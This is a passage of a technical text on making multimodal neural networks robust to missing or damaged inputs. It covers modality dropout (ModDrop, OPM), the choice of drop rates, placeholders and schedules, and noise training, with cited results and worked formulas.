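In the two-sensor example, a linear model that starts with both weights at zero would end up with weights of 1/2 each, rather than 1 and 0, because both weights receive identical updates. Deep networks are more prone to lopsided solutions. According to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), training that starts from weights near zero first approaches a solution that uses only one modality. The data determine which modality that is, and it may not be the one that reduces the error most.

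In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) measured such an imbalance in a network that recognizes hand gestures from color and depth video. The network has one branch for each kind of video, and the branches exchange information. The researchers cut off this exchange by replacing what each branch received from the other with its average over the training data. Without the exchange, the color branch lost 63% of its accuracy and the depth branch lost only 1%, because the network had learned to rely almost entirely on depth.

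Modality dropout counters this by restoring the training signal for the neglected input. In the earlier example, the error signal that all encoders share fell to 0.05 once the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.95 from audio alone. When a training step drops the audio, the model has to predict from the video. If it then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3, the signal is 0.7, or 14 times as strong.

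*MSNN-LINet* (2026) reports this kind of effect on SUN RGB-D, a dataset of indoor scenes in color and depth. Without modality dropout, the network's two streams came to depend on each other. With any of three dropout schedules, the streams contributed small, balanced amounts, 9 to 15 percentage points each, and each was better able to work alone.

The truck study is weaker evidence. Modality dropout raised accuracy by only 0.9 points with text and fault codes (from 67.9% to 68.8%) and by 0.7 points with all three inputs. Zafar and colleagues credit dropout with making fusion work, but even the full 3.5-point gain over text alone (65.3%) was not statistically significant (p = 0.21 over five test splits).

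### Dropping only one modality

In the two-sensor example, the weights stay equal because both sensors have the same drop rate. If training drops only the second sensor, the expected squared error divided by x² is

(1 − a − pb)² + p(1 − p)b².

This is zero at a = 1 and b = 0 and positive everywhere else. The model therefore becomes completely robust to losing the sensor that sometimes disappears, but only by learning to ignore it.

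Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, found the same tendency in speech recognition. They trained five systems to transcribe Mandarin from sound and lip movements, replacing from 0% to 70% of the video frames with blank ones during training. Systems trained with more blank frames did better when most or all of the video was missing but worse when the video was complete. Their transcripts, including their mistakes, also became more like those of a system that uses only sound.

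This defeats the purpose of adding video, which is to help when the sound is noisy. Dai and colleagues also note that earlier studies dropped the dominant modality instead, which reduced the imbalance and slightly improved results on complete inputs. So a developer who expects only the camera to fail may still have good reason to drop the other inputs in training.

### What ModDrop's mathematics adds

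The linear formula has another form that brings out the relationship between modalities. The square of a sum equals the sum of the squares plus all the cross-products, so one can replace Σsₖ² and rearrange:

E[(y − ŷ)²] = p(y − Σsₖ)² − p(1 − p)·Σ sₖsₘ + (1 − p)y²,

where the sum of products runs over all pairs of different modalities, counting each pair in both orders. The last term doesn't depend on the weights. Training with dropout is therefore the same as training on complete inputs with an added reward when the modalities' contributions have the same sign.

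Neverova and colleagues derived an approximate version for a single sigmoid unit, which turns the sum of the contributions into a probability σ between 0 and 1. Apart from constant factors, their result is

E[loss] ≈ p·(loss on complete inputs) − σ(1 − σ)·p(1 − p)·Σ sₖsₘ.

The derivation starts with the gradient for one weight, which is zero whenever training drops that weight's modality. For the other modalities, it replaces the average output over all combinations of kept and dropped modalities with the output at the average input, an approximation from Baldi and Sadowski. It then treats the sigmoid as a straight line near its value for complete inputs and integrates the gradient to recover the loss.

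Each product sₖsₘ contains terms of the form wᵢwⱼxᵢxⱼ, where feature i comes from one modality and feature j from another. If the features are unrelated and average zero, these terms cancel over many examples and have little effect. If the features tend to rise and fall together, the loss is lower when their weights have the same sign, and if they tend to move in opposite directions, it is lower when their weights have opposite signs. For example, laughter in the sound and a smile in the video often occur together. Dropout therefore favors a network that treats both as signs of happiness, where ordinary training might produce one that uses only one of them.

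Most useful modalities are related in this way because they all vary with the correct answer. Examples that the model already classifies confidently contribute little to the effect, because the factor σ(1 − σ) falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99.

This formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. Suppose two modalities each contribute 3 to the sum, so the sigmoid gives 0.998 when both are present. If the second is present half the time, the average output is 0.975, which is 0.025 below 1. The straight-line approximation gives a shortfall of 0.006, about a quarter of the true value. The approximation works better for ordinary dropout, where each dropped feature usually changes the sum only slightly. The formula also does not cover the hidden layers of a deep network, for which Srivastava and colleagues say an exact equivalent is hard to find.

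*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) derives exact equations for ordinary dropout in networks with one hidden layer and a very large number of inputs. In one example, two hidden units learn the same signal from noisy labels. Without dropout, they also pick up similar noise, because they always train on the same examples. With dropout, each unit trains alone part of the time, so their errors differ more and partly cancel. Each unit learns the signal less well because it gets fewer updates, but the network becomes more accurate. Whole modalities may behave similarly, but the proof does not cover them.

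*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) estimated experimentally which penalty on squared weights would best match the effect of dropout in a trained network. In narrower networks, the estimated penalty grew with more dropout, as the linear theory suggests, but this pattern did not hold for every architecture.

### ModDrop's results with missing inputs

Neverova and colleagues first tried ModDrop on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They cut each image into quarters and treated each quarter as a modality. Their baseline already used ordinary dropout on 20% of the individual inputs, and ModDrop added a 10% chance of dropping each quarter.

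With the whole digit visible, both versions misclassified 1.02% of the test images. With one quarter hidden, ModDrop reduced the error rate from the baseline's 10.74% to 2.30%. It reduced the rate from 35.91% to 7.19% with two quarters hidden, and from 68.03% to 24.88% with three. The last improvement is surprising, because at a 10% drop rate only about 0.4% of the training examples have exactly three quarters missing.

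They then used ChaLearn, a collection of Italian gestures such as those people make in conversation. The inputs were video of each hand, body movement from a motion-capture system, and a spoken word or phrase with the same meaning as the gesture. The table gives the accuracy of the network on short segments of the recordings:

| Missing input | Ordinary dropout only | With ModDrop added |
|---|---|---|
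| None | 96.77% | 96.81% |
| Left-hand video | 89.09% | 91.87% |
| Right-hand video | 81.25% | 85.36% |
| Video of both hands | 53.13% | 73.28% |
| Motion capture | 38.41% | 92.82% |
| Sound | 84.10% | 92.59% |

The baseline lost 58 points without motion capture, and ModDrop recovered 54 of them. The hand videos and sound must therefore have contained nearly all the information needed, but the baseline did not use it. Ordinary dropout on single inputs did not prevent the baseline from relying heavily on a whole modality, which fits the comparison of penalties above.

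The researchers trained each modality's encoder separately before combining them. Undertrained encoders are therefore unlikely to have caused the baseline's collapse, and most of the recovery probably came from the layers that combine the inputs.

Neverova and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison with a network trained without sound. They report the Jaccard index, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the predicted timing of each gesture overlaps the true one. When sound was missing, the joint network scored 0.789 with ordinary dropout and 0.854 with ModDrop. A network trained on only body movement and video scored 0.859, apparently at the same time scale. If so, the joint network with ModDrop almost matched the one trained without sound.

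These results are more than a decade old, and later gains have often been smaller. *PULSE* (2026), a dataset of daily activities recorded with wearable and other sensors, compares a four-modality model trained with a drop rate of 0.3 to the same model trained without dropout. Dropout raised the F1 score, averaged over five test splits, by 5.6 points on a 100-point scale when motion capture was missing and by 7.4 points when the motion sensors were missing, though only the first gain was statistically significant. It did not lower the score on complete inputs.

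Even with dropout, the model's score fell from 48.0 to 33.8 when motion capture was missing. The reported differences imply a loss of about 18 points without dropout, so dropout reduced the loss by only about a fifth. On the gesture data, ModDrop reduced it by more than nine tenths. Perhaps the other sensors in *PULSE* record less of the missing information than those in the gesture data do, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained without motion capture, so we can't tell how much of the remaining loss was avoidable.

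### Causes that dropout addresses and causes that it doesn't

Modality dropout trains the model with the placeholder used for a missing modality, so the placeholder isn't new to the model at test time. It also trains the fusion layers on incomplete inputs, so they can't depend on every modality being present. Removing the dominant modality in some steps gives weaker encoders a stronger training signal. These effects address different problems, and a single improved score doesn't show which one was responsible.

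Modality dropout cannot restore lost information. If training drops a photo of a kitchen table but keeps the question of how many cups are on it, the only useful thing the model can learn is how many cups such photos usually show. This may improve its guesses, but it also trains the model to answer when it should perhaps request another photo. To train it to make that request, a developer has to change the target answer for those examples, which standard modality dropout leaves unchanged.

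Modality dropout also doesn't train the model on inputs that are present but damaged, such as the foggy images in the last section. Still, ModDrop slightly improved accuracy under one kind of noise, which a later section covers.

Modality dropout that removes inputs independently at random also makes their absence uninformative during training. In a hospital, though, a missing scan may mean that a doctor judged the patient too healthy to need one. A model trained by dropping scans at random from complete records can't learn this, because scans are missing equally often for healthy and sick patients in its training data.

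Modality dropout works only if a missing input looks the same in use as it did in training. A failed camera may send black frames or repeat its last image, and these may not match the zeros that replaced missing images in training. Software has to detect the failure and replace the bad frames with those zeros, or the model will treat them as a real view of the road.

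## Drop rates, placeholders and schedules, and what they cost

A developer who uses modality dropout has to decide how often to drop inputs, what to put in their place, which ones to drop together and when in training to begin. Each decision affects accuracy both with complete inputs and with an input missing, and a choice that improves one can reduce the other.

### How often to drop an input

In *AffectVerse*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied the drop rate in a model that recognizes emotions in video clips. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts video, sound and text, and added a module that predicts how the video and sound will continue. The language model uses these predictions along with the clip. During training, dropout sometimes leaves the module with only the video or only the sound.

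Without dropout, the missing-modality gap was 5.12 points. A drop rate of 0.15 cut the gap by 63%, to about 1.9 points, and lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.57 points. A rate of 0.30 cut the gap to 0.66 points but lowered the score on complete inputs by 1.95 points.

The gap at 0.30 looks impressive, but a gap also shrinks when the complete-input score falls. Adding the cost to the remaining gap shows how well the model does with an input missing. The table measures both scores from the complete-input score of the model trained without dropout:

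| Drop rate | Complete inputs | Missing-modality gap | One input missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.12 | −5.12 |
| 0.15 | −0.57 | 1.89 | −2.46 |
| 0.30 | −1.95 | 0.66 | −2.61 |

So even with an input missing, a drop rate of 0.30 did slightly worse than 0.15. This calculation assumes that all the figures are averages over the same tests, and a difference of 0.15 points could easily be chance, but the results give no reason to choose 0.30.

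The same problem is clearer in a recommendation system. In *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation*, Yang and Zhang (2026) trained models to predict a shopper's next purchase from the images and descriptions of earlier ones. For beauty products, a model trained without dropout included the right product in its top ten suggestions 0.72% of the time with complete inputs and 0.31% of the time without text. A drop rate of 0.3 changed these figures to 0.63% and 0.57%, which is better overall if text is often missing. A rate of 0.5 gave 0.56% and 0.48%, both worse than at 0.3.

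Yang and Zhang also tried an extra loss that trains the model to predict image features from text features and vice versa. They recommend it for simple models when much of the text is missing, but it lowered accuracy without text from 0.57% to 0.51%. The share of accuracy retained without text rose from 90% to 98% only because accuracy with complete inputs fell even more, to 0.52%.

A higher drop rate sometimes improves accuracy when inputs are missing. In *MSNN-LINet*, the network for indoor scenes, raising the maximum probability of blanking the color or depth input from 0.48 to 0.8 increased accuracy from 33.7% to 35.1% with color alone and from 35.7% to 37.3% with depth alone, but lowered it from 45.2% to 44.1% with both inputs. At 0.8, only about a fifth of the training examples have both inputs, so the network has few examples from which to learn to combine them.

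Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often inputs go missing in use. If dropout costs c points on complete inputs and gains g points on incomplete ones, it raises average accuracy only when the share of incomplete inputs is above

c / (c + g).

For the emotion model at a rate of 0.15, c is 0.57 and g is 2.66 (5.12 − 2.46), so the threshold is about 18%. If the share of clips lacking an input is below that, the model without dropout has the better average. But an average weights all errors equally, and a developer may accept a lower average to avoid a dangerous failure.

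The loss in accuracy can be much larger. Compared with the standard BEVFusion, the version that Zhang and colleagues trained with modality dropout scored 10.8 mAP lower on clean inputs, 12.1 lower without cameras, and 12.1 higher without LiDAR. By the formula above, the LiDAR would have to be missing more than 47% of the time for average mAP to improve, even if the cameras never failed. No car would operate with LiDAR missing that often, so the only good argument for this version is that the standard one scores zero without LiDAR.

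*MambaFusion*, by contrast, combines dropout with a high score on complete inputs. It uses a drop rate of 0.15 in the layers that fuse the two sensors and reaches 74.9 mAP on nuScenes, the best result in its comparison. It also keeps about two thirds of its mAP without LiDAR. But the detector also estimates how reliable each sensor is at each location and weights that sensor's features accordingly. None of the main ablations, which remove one component at a time, isolates the dropout, so its contribution is unknown.

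A given drop rate also leaves fewer complete training examples when there are more modalities. If each modality is dropped independently at a rate of 0.3, 49% of examples keep both modalities when there are two, but only 24% keep all of them when there are four. *PULSE* uses this rate with four modalities: motion capture, eye tracking, motion sensors worn on the hands, and electrical signals from the forearm muscles. Only 1.9% of its training examples contain the muscle signals alone.

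The *PULSE* model had an F1 score of 15.3 when given only muscle signals at test time, compared with 48.0 when given all four inputs. Models trained on muscle signals alone did not do much better, scoring 14.9 and 20.2 in separate tests. Most of the fall in score is therefore probably due to how little information these signals carry about the activity, which a different drop rate could not change.

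*PULSE* provides only weak evidence on whether dropout reduces performance. With all four inputs, the F1 score was 46.0 without dropout and 48.0 with it, but the standard deviation across the five test splits was about 6 points. The data come from 40 young volunteers in a single laboratory, so effects of a few points are hard to detect.

### Zeros or a learned placeholder

Zeros are the simplest placeholder, but a developer can instead use a learned vector, or token, which is adjusted during training like any other weight. Gu, Saito and Ma (2025) compared the two in *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout for Disease Detection*, using models that combine chest CT scans with tables of patient data. The three tasks were detecting a blood clot in the lungs, predicting lung cancer within one year, and predicting it within two years.

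To see what a learned token adds, take one unit in the first fusion layer. Let z be the image features, t the table features, w_z and w_t the unit's weights, and b its bias. The unit's input is

w_z · z + w_t · t + b.

When the image is missing, replacing it with zeros reduces the unit's input to w_t · t + b. Replacing it with a learned token e gives w_t · t + (b + w_z · e), which changes the unit's bias. This change can switch the unit on or off, much as the mask did in the two-sensor network in the last section. With zeros, the network has to detect the absence from the lack of any image contribution, which is harder if the contributions of real image features can also cancel out.

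*MSNN-LINet* uses zeros for the opposite reason, to keep a missing input from having any effect. Its convolutions have no bias terms, so an input of zeros adds exactly zero to the stream that combines color and depth. Batch normalization rescales features by their mean and spread over a batch of examples, so including the blanked examples would distort the scaling of the real images. *MSNN-LINet* therefore computes these statistics only from examples in which the input is present.

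In Gu and colleagues' ablation, learned tokens did slightly better than zeros, but mainly in one task. For predicting cancer within a year from the CT scan alone, random dropping with zeros had an AUROC of 0.707. Replacing the zeros with learned tokens raised this to about 0.74, as did training on every combination of inputs (described below), and doing both gave 0.751. With the scan alone, all four versions scored between 0.796 and 0.800 on one of the other two tasks and between 0.714 and 0.728 on the other. Gu and colleagues used one random seed, so the smaller differences mean little.

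Dropout barely changed scores in this study when both inputs were present. Scores for detecting clots ranged from 0.836 to 0.840 with dropout, compared with 0.837 without it. Differences on the two cancer tasks were similarly small.

The model also performed well without the table. Even with plain random dropping and zeros, it detected clots from the scan alone with an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.778 for the image model that supplied its encoder. Sui and colleagues found the opposite in their text-and-image study, where joint models that had lost an input did worse than single-input models. One likely reason for the difference is that Gu and colleagues froze their pretrained encoders, so joint training could not degrade them. Only the fusion and output layers, with 2.5 million weights, were trained to handle missing inputs.

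### Sampling combinations or training on all of them

Ordinary modality dropout trains on one randomly chosen combination of inputs per step. Gu and colleagues instead compute the loss for every combination in the same step. With an image and a table, it is

L = −log p(y | image, table) − λ · [log p(y | image) + log p(y | table)],

where y is the correct answer and λ sets the weight of the single-input terms. They used λ = 1 and found that values from 0.5 to 2 worked about as well.

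With λ = 1, the three combinations count equally, as they would on average if one were picked at random at each training step. Computing all three makes the updates less noisy, because they no longer depend on which combination was picked. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the gain was again largest for predicting cancer within a year from the scan alone.

The disadvantage of training on every combination of modalities is the number of combinations, which is 2ᴷ − 1 for K modalities, or 1,023 for ten. How soon this becomes a problem depends on the fusion layers' share of the computing time, since the encoders need to run only once per example. Suppose the encoders take 99% of the time in an ordinary step and the fusion layers take 1%. Training on every combination then takes 1.14 times as long with four modalities, 2.3 times as long with seven and 11 times as long with ten. The extra computation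 begins to exceed the original amount at about seven modalities.

A vision-language model reaches its limit much sooner because fusion happens inside the language model, which does most of the computing. With three modalities, each step would already take up to seven times as long.

A compromise is to train on the complete input and on each modality alone. The formula above does this if one adds a term for each new modality. It needs only K + 1 predictions for K modalities, so four modalities need five predictions instead of 15. But it leaves out the cases where only one of the four inputs is missing, which is often the most likely fault. A better compromise might be to always compute the prediction from the complete input and add predictions from a few random combinations, sampling the most likely faults most often.

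### Matching the losses that occur in use

Choosing combinations by how likely they are matters even more when each example contains many items, such as a shopper's history of ten products, each with an image and a description. Yang and Zhang remove a modality from the whole history at once, so with a drop rate of 0.3, the model trains on histories without any text 30% of the time.

The obvious alternative is to decide separately for each product whether to drop its description. At the same drop rate, all ten descriptions would then be missing in only 0.3¹⁰ of cases, or about six in a million, so the model would hardly ever have to predict from images alone.

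Yang and Zhang argue that real catalogs lose data in blocks. A whole product category may lack descriptions, or an image server failure may remove many pictures at once. They found that 34% of toys and 48% of beauty products had no description. A model that has learned to fill gaps from neighboring products cannot do so if all the descriptions in a history are missing.

Their tests with whole modalities removed support training with modality dropout. In the scientific supplies category, a simple model tested without any text kept 40% of its accuracy, and 83% after training with dropout. Its accuracy with complete inputs also rose slightly. With dropout, the share of accuracy kept by another model, IISAN, rose from 18% to 56%, but its accuracy with complete inputs fell by 4.4%. A third model, fMRLRec, kept 94% without dropout and gained only five points with it. Dropout improved results in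 11 of the 16 combinations of model and product category.

In another test, Yang and Zhang removed each image and each description independently with a probability of 95%. The simple model kept 61% of its accuracy when trained with modality dropout and 22% when trained without it. The training removed a modality from entire histories, so it didn't match the pattern of missing inputs in the test. The result therefore seems to count against the argument for matching the two.

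At such a high rate, however, the two patterns are nearly the same, because all ten products lack text with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A test at 70% is a better check, because only 2.8% of ten-product histories then have no text. On two other product categories, the model kept 71% to 78% of its accuracy with dropout and 46% to 53% without it. Training with text missing from whole histories therefore also helped when text was missing from scattered products. Training with text missing from scattered products might have helped more, but Yang and Zhang did not compare the two.

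The 61% is also partly due to a third source of information, a learned vector for every product in the catalog. The model can use this vector to identify what a shopper bought even when the image and text are missing. A new product has no purchase record from which to learn a vector, so the model would probably handle a missing description much worse.

In speech recognition, Dai and colleagues compared a system whose training sometimes removed all of the video with one whose training removed about half of the frames in several patterns. When half of the video was missing in testing, the character error rate (lower is better) was 24.56% after whole-video dropping and 23.37% after partial dropping. When all of it was missing, the rates were 25.46% and 25.64%. Each system did better than the other on the kind of loss it had trained on, although the second difference is small and the systems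 may have differed in other ways.

The drop rates for separate modalities can follow the same principle. In the *PULSE* recordings, muscle signals are available about 99% of the time and motion capture about 81%, yet the training drops both at a rate of 0.3. If the goal is the best average accuracy, each combination of available inputs should appear in training as often as it will in use. But the training data would then contain almost no examples of a dangerous fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours. It makes sense to simulate the same combinations of failures that occur in use, but more often.

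### When to start dropping

Early in training, a network has not yet learned to combine its inputs, so frequent dropping might prevent it from ever learning to do so. A developer can avoid this by raising the drop rate gradually. *MSNN-LINet* uses the schedule

p(t) = p_max · min(1, (t + 1)/30),

where t counts passes through the data, or epochs, starting from zero. With p_max = 0.48, the probability of blanking an input is 1.6% in the first epoch and reaches 48% in the thirtieth.

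The table compares this with dropping at the full rate from the start and with a late start, in which dropping begins after 20 epochs and takes 15 more to reach the full rate. Each figure is the accuracy averaged over 19 types of indoor scene:

| Schedule | Both inputs | Color only | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 43.5% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| Full rate from the first epoch | 43.2% | 32.9% | 33.7% |
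| Late start | 43.8% | 33.7% | 36.5% |
| Gradual increase | 45.2% | 33.7% | 35.7% |

Every schedule more than doubled accuracy with only one input, and the differences between schedules were much smaller. The paper states that every schedule also improved accuracy with both inputs, but starting dropout in the first epoch lowered it by 0.3 points. Starting late raised it by 0.3 points. With 4,659 test images, both differences could easily be due to chance.

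The 1.7-point gain from a gradual increase is more promising. *MSNN-LINet* attributes it to a smooth transition, since the late start visibly disturbed the first-layer weights when dropping began. However, the comparison may favor the gradual schedule. The paper describes separate searches for the best training settings with no dropout and with a gradual increase. If the other two schedules reused the gradual schedule's settings, they were at a disadvantage. On a smaller dataset of indoor scenes, the gradual schedule beat no dropout by only 0.7 points with both inputs.

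A model that starts from pretrained weights may need dropout less. After pretraining on 100,000 other pairs of color and depth images, the network without dropout scored 36.5% with color alone and 37.2% with depth alone. Gradual dropout raised these scores to 39.2% and 38.4%, much smaller gains than those in the table. But the pretraining may itself have used dropout, in which case this comparison understates dropout's effect.

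### Which modality to drop more often

A schedule can also adapt to whichever modality dominates training. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced OPM in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*. OPM drops only the stronger modality, and drops it more often as its lead grows.

At each training step, OPM estimates the probability that each modality would give the correct answer by itself. In a model with two modalities, let ρ be the stronger one's average probability divided by the weaker one's. The drop rate for the stronger modality in the next step is

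q = q_base · (1 + λ · tanh(ρ − 1)),

and the weaker modality stays in place. The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as ρ grows, so q_base sets the lowest drop rate and λ limits the increase. For example, if audio averages 0.6 and video 0.3, then ρ = 2. With q_base = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the model loses its audio with a probability of 0.55 in the next step. If the video later overtakes the audio, OPM starts dropping the video instead.

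Wei and colleagues compared OPM with ModDrop, which keeps its drop rates fixed. These are accuracies with complete inputs:

| Dataset | No dropout | ModDrop | OPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotions, sound and video) | 66.9% | 69.9% | 75.1% |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions, sound and video) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| UCF-101 (actions, color and movement) | 80.5% | 81.4% | 81.9% |

Here dropout improved accuracy even when nothing was missing, so it does not always lower accuracy on complete inputs. Ordinary dropout of single units slightly lowered accuracy on all three datasets, which suggests that the benefit came from removing whole modalities. However, the large gain on CREMA-D depends partly on the model. When the network added the two modalities' features instead of concatenating them, OPM raised accuracy only from 60.8% to 63.4%.

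The gain was smallest on UCF-101, the only one of the three datasets where the encoders started from pretrained weights. That fits the idea that dropping the stronger modality mainly helps encoders that joint training would otherwise leave undertrained. But UCF-101 also had the highest baseline accuracy, which left less room for improvement.

### The harm from dropping the weaker modality

Dai and colleagues' speech systems, which came to rely more on sound when training dropped video frames, show the cost of dropping only the weaker modality. Their recordings come from homes with a television on and several people talking at once, so lip movements are useful for telling the speakers apart. These are the character error rates of the main versions:

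| Training | Full video | Half the video missing | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13% | 25.13% | 25.13% |
| Sound and video, no dropout | 21.14% | 25.57% | 26.65% |
| Dropout in every example | 23.26% | 24.27% | 25.91% |
| Dropout in half of the examples | 21.72% | 23.37% | 25.64% |
| Dropout with a teacher model | 21.11% | 22.78% | 25.45% |

Dropping frames in every example removed more than half of the benefit that video had brought with complete inputs. Keeping half of the examples complete reduced this loss to 0.58 points. According to the formula for average accuracy, dropout would then raise the average only if more than 36% of the recordings had no video at all. The threshold is lower if recordings usually lose only part of their video, because dropout improved accuracy more than twice as much with half of the video missing as with all of it missing.

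Dai and colleagues used a teacher model to remove the increase in error that dropout caused with full video. They first trained a system on complete recordings and froze it. They then trained a copy on recordings with missing frames, and penalized the copy when its internal vectors differed from those the frozen system computed from the complete recording. This penalty kept the copy from reducing its error simply by ignoring the video. Its error rate with full video was 21.11%, essentially the same as without dropout.

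Dropping the sound as well as the video, which might have corrected the imbalance, helped little. With full video, a system trained with either all the video or all the sound dropped had an error rate of 22.00%, compared with 22.08% for one trained with only the video dropped. Without video, it did worse, with an error rate of 26.78% compared with 25.46%. This seems to conflict with OPM's gains, but Dai and colleagues started from pretrained sound and video encoders, so there may have been less undertraining to correct.

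With no video, every version in the table still made more errors than the sound-only system. To fix this, Dai and colleagues added a small set of extra weights to the sound branch. When the video is missing, the software switches these weights on and skips the video branch. The best version had an error rate of 24.94%, slightly below the sound-only system's 25.13%. But they had doubled the sound data used to train its extra weights, and a smaller version without the additional data reached only 25.35%. The extra data may explain why the best version beat the sound-only system.

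## How training with simulated noise works

Training with simulated noise deliberately damages some of the training inputs, so that the model has to produce the right answer despite the damage. This prepares the model for damaged inputs, whereas modality dropout only prepares it for missing ones.

### The procedure

The software randomly selects which training examples to corrupt. For each selected example, it picks a modality, a type of corruption and a severity, then applies the corruption to that modality's input. The correct answer stays the same, and the training step continues as usual.

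Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues used this procedure in *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026) to train a model for a cellular base station that sends its signal to a passing car in one of 64 narrow beams. The model picks the beam from five camera images, five LiDAR scans and two GPS readings of the car's position. They combined noise training with modality dropout by leaving 50% of the training examples clean, damaging one input in 20%, removing one input in another 20%, and damaging one input and removing another in the remaining 10%.

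The type of corruption depends on the modality. For camera images, Hosseini and colleagues add random noise to each pixel, blur the image by averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, or blank out a rectangle one-fifth of the image's height and width. They imitate fog by blending the image with white. For LiDAR, they turn each scan into a top-down picture and delete 40% of the occupied cells at random. They shift the GPS track, make it drift, or freeze it at its first position.

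*Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) mixes babble, music or another voice into the speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, so the noise has ten times the power of the speech. It also covers the speaker's mouth in the video with pictures of objects. For text, *Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Double Information Bottleneck* (2025) replaces or moves 10% of the tokens, and *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) blanks out parts of the text in its robustness tests.

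Keeping the original label is safe only if the damage doesn't change the correct answer. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review reverses the sentiment, so the original label would teach the model something false. If a blur hides the answer completely, the label trains the model to guess, just as it does when the photo is missing.

Kim and colleagues use the clean recording as an additional target. A student model receives damaged frames and learns to reproduce the vectors that a teacher model computes from the clean ones. The student predicts clean audio vectors from damaged video, and clean video vectors from damaged audio. Ordinary training on damaged recordings helped somewhat but left many errors when the damage was heavy. Adding this step beforehand reduced those errors.

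### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

For a linear model, the effect of random noise is easy to calculate. Suppose the model predicts w · x, and training adds independent noise ε with mean zero and variance v to every feature. The expected squared error is

E[(y − w · (x + ε))²] = (y − w · x)² + v · Σwᵢ².

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero. Training with noise therefore has the same effect as training on clean data with a penalty equal to the noise variance v times the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 3 and 4 and v = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25.

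A deep network has no single weight for each feature, but its gradient ∇f measures how quickly the output f changes when each input value changes. If the noise is small and the network is smooth, then

E[(y − f(x + ε))²] ≈ (y − f(x))² + v · ‖∇f(x)‖² − v · (y − f(x)) · ∇²f(x),

where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives. The middle term penalizes sensitivity to small changes in the input. As Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023) recount in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that under certain assumptions, training with noise is equivalent to adding a penalty of this type, known as Tikhonov regularization. In 1996, An objected that the equivalence isn't exact, because noise also adds a term that depends on the model's remaining errors. This is the last term in the formula. It averages out if the model's predictions are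 right on average for each input, which is rarely true early in training.

The penalty depends on how the noise varies within a modality. Suppose each of the photo's 1,000 features in the dropout example has a weight of 0.001. Independent noise on each feature adds a penalty of 0.001v, because the noise mostly cancels out when the model sums the features. If the noise instead shifts every feature by the same random amount, the penalty is v times the square of the summed weights, or v, which is a thousand times as large. Independent noise on each pixel therefore does little to reduce a model's reliance on the photo as a whole, but a shift that affects the whole photo can reduce it. Hosseini and colleagues' GPS noise is shared in this way, with one random offset for the entire track.

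Noise training cannot replace modality dropout. In the earlier example of two identical sensors, if the distance has a mean square of 1, training with noise of variance 0.1 on each reading gives both sensors a weight of 1/(2 + 0.1), or 0.48. When both sensors work, the prediction is about 5% too low, compared with 33% too high after dropout at a rate of 0.5. But if one sensor fails and reads zero, the prediction falls to 48% of the true distance.

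### Two sensors of different quality

Now suppose that the errors of the two sensors are independent and have variances of 1 and 4. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w² · 1 + (1 − w)² · 4.

This is smallest at w = 0.8, where it equals 0.8. In general, the best weight for each sensor is inversely proportional to its variance. A model trained under these conditions will learn weights close to 0.8 and 0.2.

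If dirt then raises the first sensor's variance to 9, the same weights give an error variance of 0.64 × 9 + 0.04 × 4 = 5.92. Using the second sensor alone would give 4. Changing the weights to 4/13 and 9/13 would reduce it further, to 2.77, because even a poor sensor adds some information.

A developer could include the dirty sensor in training. If the first sensor is dirty in half of the examples, its average variance is 5, and the best fixed weights are about 0.44 and 0.56:

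| Weights | Error variance, first sensor clean | Error variance, first sensor dirty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 5.92 | 3.36 |
| Fixed at 0.44 and 0.56 | 1.43 | 3.01 | 2.22 |
| Second sensor only | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Adjusted to the sensor's condition | 0.80 | 2.77 | 1.78 |

With fixed weights, training with noise halves the error variance when the sensor is dirty but almost doubles it when the sensor is clean. The weights fit the mixture of noise in the training data, so they suit neither condition. A model that can estimate the sensor's condition avoids this problem by using one pair of weights for a clean sensor and another for a dirty one.

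### How a network learns to judge its inputs

A network can learn to estimate an input's quality without quality labels if the damage leaves traces. Random noise makes neighboring pixels differ even on a plain wall, and blur removes sharp edges. Suppose one part of a network measures the grain in a photo and another part uses this to set the weight of the photo's features. Training lowers the weight when there is a lot of grain, because relying on a grainy photo often leads to errors, and raises it when there is little, because a clean photo is useful.

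The training data must include both clean and noisy examples. The network would have no reason to vary the weight if every photo were equally noisy, and it couldn't learn what grain implies from clean photos alone. Other parts of the input can also help indicate whether a photo is degraded. A photo with no edges is probably blurred if it shows a kitchen, but may be sharp if it shows the sky.

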